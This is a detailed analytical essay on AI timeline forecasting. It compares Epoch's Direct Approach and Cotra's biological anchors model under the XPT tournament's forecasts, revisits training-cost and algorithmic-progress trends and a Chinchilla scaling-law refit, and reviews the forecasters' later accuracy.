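| Stated answer | Most credence a superforecaster could give the model | Most credence an expert could give it |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2070 | 7% | 25% |
| AGI by 2070 | 25% | 38% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 54% | 93% |

The last row uses the model's probabilities for 2050, which are 38% and 49%.

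The calculation treats each group's median as one person's view and assumes that the stated and implied figures refer to the same event. It also assumes that the forecasts of spending and algorithms were sincere and would stay the same if the model were right. The last assumption is doubtful for spending, which would probably rise if developers knew how much compute TAI needed. With Epoch's own inputs, M is 76% and the superforecasters' figure falls from 7% to 5%.

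The limits are also generous because they use q = 0, which means TAI has no chance of arriving by 2070 if the model is wrong. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 5% chance in that case could give the model at most 17% credence, rather than 25%.

If the events differ, the limits no longer measure belief in the model. A superforecaster could be certain of the compute requirement and still answer 3.75%, because they think enough compute has only a 7% chance of leading to 15% growth. I would therefore put little weight on the first row. The second row is a better guide to what participants thought when surveyed, and it is compatible with a substantial minority credence in the model. The third row comes from more careful forecasting by fewer people, and it hardly limits the experts' credence. But a high limit doesn't mean that anyone believed the model, since a forecaster can expect AGI for reasons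 unrelated to scaling laws.

### The same forecasts in Cotra's model

Cotra's biological anchors model, which FRI used in July 2023, bases its compute requirement on comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning, all of evolution and the information in the genome.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Hadshar got a probability of transformative AI of about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs had given 46% by 2050. Hadshar's timelines post from three days earlier gives the superforecasters' median as about 2080, but the probabilities above fit 2090 better.

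The gap between stated and implied timelines therefore appears in both models, but its size depends on which model FRI used. With the 35% figure, a superforecaster could give the model at most 11% credence using the TAI answer and at most 37% using the AGI answer.

Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs, combining their 5th percentile for chip prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms. The median moved to about 2065, the year the Direct Approach gives with their central inputs. Changing the model therefore made as much difference as moving from the superforecasters' central inputs to their most aggressive ones. Apart from the hardware forecasts, the difference between the models' results presumably comes mostly from the compute requirement. Cotra's model is very sensitive to that requirement, as Hadshar warned. *Contra Alexander's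 Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to a 2026 retrospective, calls estimating it the hard part of the exercise.

Hadshar didn't find the superforecasters' inputs especially plausible. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a personal post disclosing work for FRI, Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer on four of the five inputs: the current price of compute, its rate of decline, the cost of the largest run by 2025, and the growth in spending after that. Hadshar favored the superforecasters only on algorithmic progress. Their spending forecast for 2024 already looked so wrong that Hadshar was inclined to ignore their longer-run figures.

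Hadshar guessed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $650 million and that this figure would double every three years. It would then reach about $210 billion by 2050, close to the $320 billion in Epoch's middle case and about 700 times what the superforecasters expected. With these and Hadshar's other guesses, Cotra's model gave about a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's own inputs. Hadshar had not formed a view on how much compute would be required, and so did not adopt the 53% as a personal forecast.

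## What happened to the model and the forecasts after August 2023

Epoch kept revising its model for another six months, while the tournament's forecasts did not change. Three days after FRI's post, Epoch made the two bug fixes. In October 2023 it raised its default rates for spending and algorithmic progress. It had based spending growth on the trend for the very largest training runs, and now used the trend across all the significant runs in its dataset. In January 2024 it stopped scaling its charts as if TAI were certain to arrive by 2100. In March 2024 it turned off the interactive features to suit its new website and linked to the code instead.

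The January change doesn't affect FRI's results. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability reached 50% in about 2065 and only 66% by 2100, so FRI was already using unscaled probabilities.

### From 2036 to 2029

| Source of Epoch's default result | Median year of TAI | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's post, August 2023 | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Convergence Analysis, May 2024 | 2033 | – | 79% |
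| Epoch's page as it now stands | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

Convergence Analysis published the 2033 figure two months after Epoch switched off the interactive model, so the figure presumably comes from an earlier session. Epoch doesn't date the 2029 figure. The text around it includes the October 2023 spending range, and the change log ends on 5 March 2024, so the figure most likely dates from between those two dates.

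Epoch's new range for growth in spending was 146–246% a year, up from 34–91.4%, which means that spending multiplies by about 2.5 to 3.5 each year. The same page puts historical growth from 2015 to 2022 at 25.9–151.3% a year. The new range is not a misprint, because it can be derived from its source, Cottier's 2023 analysis of many systems. Hadshar quotes that analysis as finding growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. Narrowing that interval to 80% around its midpoint gives 0.391 to 0.539 orders of magnitude a year, which matches Epoch's range.

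Epoch never updated the page's technical appendix to match the model. The appendix still has the old spending range and the estimate of 0.35–0.75 OOM a year for algorithmic progress, which Epoch dropped in July 2023. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix should get a later median than 2029.

In the middle case, the October change raises the cost of the largest run in 2030 from under $2 billion to about $90 billion. With faster algorithmic progress as well, this gives roughly two orders of magnitude more effective compute in that year. Under the old defaults, adding that much would have taken three or four more years, so the change is about the right size to explain the move from 2036 to 2033. It would also leave the probability by 2100 almost unchanged, as the table shows, because spending and algorithms eventually reach the same ceilings.

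The median's move from 2033 to 2029 needs another explanation, because the probability by 2100 also rose by 12 points, and faster growth towards the same ceilings can't account for much of that rise. Either the ceilings rose or the compute requirement fell. The five-sevenths rescaling would lower the requirement by about the right amount, but Epoch dates it to July 2023, before either of the earlier medians appeared. Perhaps the simulations behind those medians didn't include the rescaling.

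FRI had replaced Epoch's growth rates with the tournament's, so the October change would leave the superforecasters' date of 2065 and the experts' date of 2052 unchanged. A lower compute requirement would make both dates earlier.

### A new estimate of the scaling law

In April 2024 Epoch published an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla scaling law, on which the compute requirement depends. The team couldn't get DeepMind's data, so it read the data points off a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and fitted the formula again, leaving out five outliers. As Convergence Analysis recounts, the original constants fitted the points badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind used 20, which agrees with Epoch's new fit. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to get the precision it reported, and it probably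 had about 400.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Epoch's new fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The higher β affects the forecast most, because it makes the loss fall faster as training data grows. With the new constants, Epoch's central threshold and slowdown require a little over 10^32 FLOP before the rescaling, compared with 10^35 with the old constants. After the rescaling, the requirement is a little over 10^30 FLOP.

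Convergence Analysis tested the new constants in a Python notebook that Epoch had published, because the interactive model didn't let users edit the scaling law.

| Notebook result | Original constants | New constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of TAI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Chance by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median compute requirement (FLOP) | 10^36 | 10^34 |

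The notebook's assumptions differ from the interactive model's, so 2044 is not an update of the 2033 or 2029 figures. Convergence Analysis offers the ten-year shift as a rough guide to the new constants' effect elsewhere, but the interactive model's median was already so early that it had much less room to move earlier.

The new fit also supports the concern about the floor, E, which must be accurate to within a few thousandths of a nat. Both teams fitted the same experiments, but their estimates of E differ by 0.13 nats, about thirty times the excess loss that the central case allows. Epoch's estimate has a standard error of 0.03, and putting the five outliers back raises E by another 0.07. No one can tell from data like this whether a current kind of model could ever get within 0.0044 nats of human text.

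### How much the staff poll matters

Convergence Analysis also varied the slowdown factor and the threshold in the interactive model. Epoch had taken both from its staff poll.

| Change to Epoch's default inputs | Median year of TAI |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2–5 | 2076 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 2057 |

A smaller slowdown means the judge is more perceptive and harder to fool, so TAI comes later. Convergence Analysis found none of these values wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model takes into account that no training run had yet led to TAI.

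Raising the threshold tenfold moved the median by 24 years. The superforecasters' figures for current spending, spending growth and the rate of algorithmic progress had together moved it by 29 years. The threshold's 80% interval spans a factor of more than a hundred, so a tenfold change is well within what Epoch's staff considered possible.

### What training runs have cost

The tournament's question was about the compute cost of the largest AI experiment, so the forecasts are best compared with the cost of a single final training run. Epoch AI estimates this cost from hardware wear and energy use during the run. Developing a model costs much more, because staff account for 29–49% of the total and developers run many experiments before the final one.

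Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, out of about $5 billion spent on compute for research and development. The $500 million covers every released model, including GPT-4.5, so it is an upper limit for any one of them. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their 95th percentile was $70 million. A single run would have reached $70 million if it took 14% of the $500 million.

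Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026. In 2023 dollars, the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions. If GPT-4 cost $43–50 million, the record is roughly $400–500 million.

| | Largest training run in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' trend | $41m |
| Experts' trend | $76m |
| Epoch's default, August 2023 | $260m |
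| Record by July 2026, estimated | $400–500m |
| Epoch's default, October 2023 | $1.6bn |

Both groups' forecasts of the cost of the largest training runs were far too low. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was about $300 million, which developers had probably passed by 2026. The top of their range for 2050 was about $1 billion, and Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than that by 2027 if the trend continued.

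Epoch's October revision also fits the data poorly. A tenfold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026 is growth of 100% a year, just above the top of the range Epoch gave up and well below the bottom of the one it adopted. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, had found faster growth for the largest models, about 2.8-fold a year. Either growth has slowed since or the database is missing some expensive runs, which is quite possible because Epoch has cost estimates for only some of the models in it.

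Other widely quoted figures are much larger because they cover more than a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These are company-wide totals. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if trends continue. On the superforecasters' trend, the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $57 million. The two figures differ by a factor of several thousand, but this overstates the gap because a data center remains in use after one training run ends.

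### Faster algorithms

The superforecasters' median for algorithmic progress, the tournament's other input to the model, also turned out too low. It was 0.19 OOM a year, or about 1.5-fold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's model, uses estimates from Epoch that put progress at about 3-fold a year, or 0.48 OOM. Cotra had assumed even slower progress than the superforecasters, about 30% a year. She had adjusted the ImageNet trend downward because a transformative task seemed harder to optimize for than a narrow benchmark.

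Cotra and the forecasters had relied on the same OpenAI data series on the compute needed to match AlexNet. As the retrospective explains, later research found that the measured pace of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the obvious ways to reduce the compute it required, while far more improvement was still possible at the frontier.

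The problem seems to come more from the fixed, old target than from the use of images. Epoch's own baseline of about 0.4 OOM a year also came from computer vision, and it is close to the newer estimate. But Epoch's multiplier of 0.66 reduced the rate to 0.28 OOM a year in the middle case of August 2023 and 0.34 after the October revision. Epoch's model therefore also used a slower rate of progress than the newer estimate, but the gap was much larger with the superforecasters' inputs, which gave a central rate of only 0.10 OOM a year.

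The mistake was to use the forecasters' answer to question 48 for frontier models. The question was about AlexNet's level of performance, and progress on that may well have slowed as the forecasters expected, so none of this shows that their answer was wrong.

The retrospective draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch's data. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute, so most of the error came from algorithmic progress.

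*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that Cotra's uncertain compute requirement turned out not to matter very much. This is reasonable while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because a disagreement of three orders of magnitude (OOM) about the requirement then changes the date by only about three years. The requirement matters more when growth is slow. With the superforecasters' inputs, spending and algorithms together add only about 0.13 OOM a year, not counting hardware, and the same disagreement could change the date by a decade. The disagreement would also matter if spending or algorithms reached their ceilings before developers reached the requirement.

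### The forecasters' record on AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

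| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

None of these four questions concerned the cost or efficiency of training, so the averages don't measure how accurate FRI's inputs to the Direct Approach were. They do show an error in the same direction. Better language models raised all four scores together, so the results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

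Other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

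The XPT's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the true amount, and the domain experts' was 60 times. The superforecasters expected slower change than the domain experts did, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

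Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The medians of their forecasts were more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even these were not clearly more accurate than the rule. This supports Epoch's way of choosing inputs over that of the teams who applied a modest multiplier to current costs. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favored the rule, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extending a trend for two years is also much safer than extending it to 2050.

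FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. The test didn't cover timelines, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate forecasters expected AGI sooner. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, experts as a whole gave it 3%, and AI experts gave it 9%.

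### Newer forecasts and models

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI, 2025) launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. It planned to question them roughly every month, which would let them respond to new evidence, as the XPT's participants could not after October 2022. FRI's 2026 survey of economists and forecasters still found that they expected economic growth far below 15% a year, even in a scenario of rapid AI progress.

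The methods used in timelines models have also changed. The Direct Approach extends trends in spending and algorithms without modeling what causes them. Davidson's model includes the economic processes behind those trends and lets AI speed up the research that improves AI. This feedback had moved the median from 2053 to 2043 before Crox changed any of the inputs. Epoch AI acknowledges that models like its own can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

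The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looks at the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take to do them. The evaluation organization METR tracks this "time horizon" for each new model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin serious self-improvement once its horizon was somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Researchers can measure time horizons on today's systems, whereas the Direct Approach depends on a slowdown factor that Epoch had no reliable data for. But the horizon needed for serious self-improvement is still a guess, as the 21,000-token threshold was.
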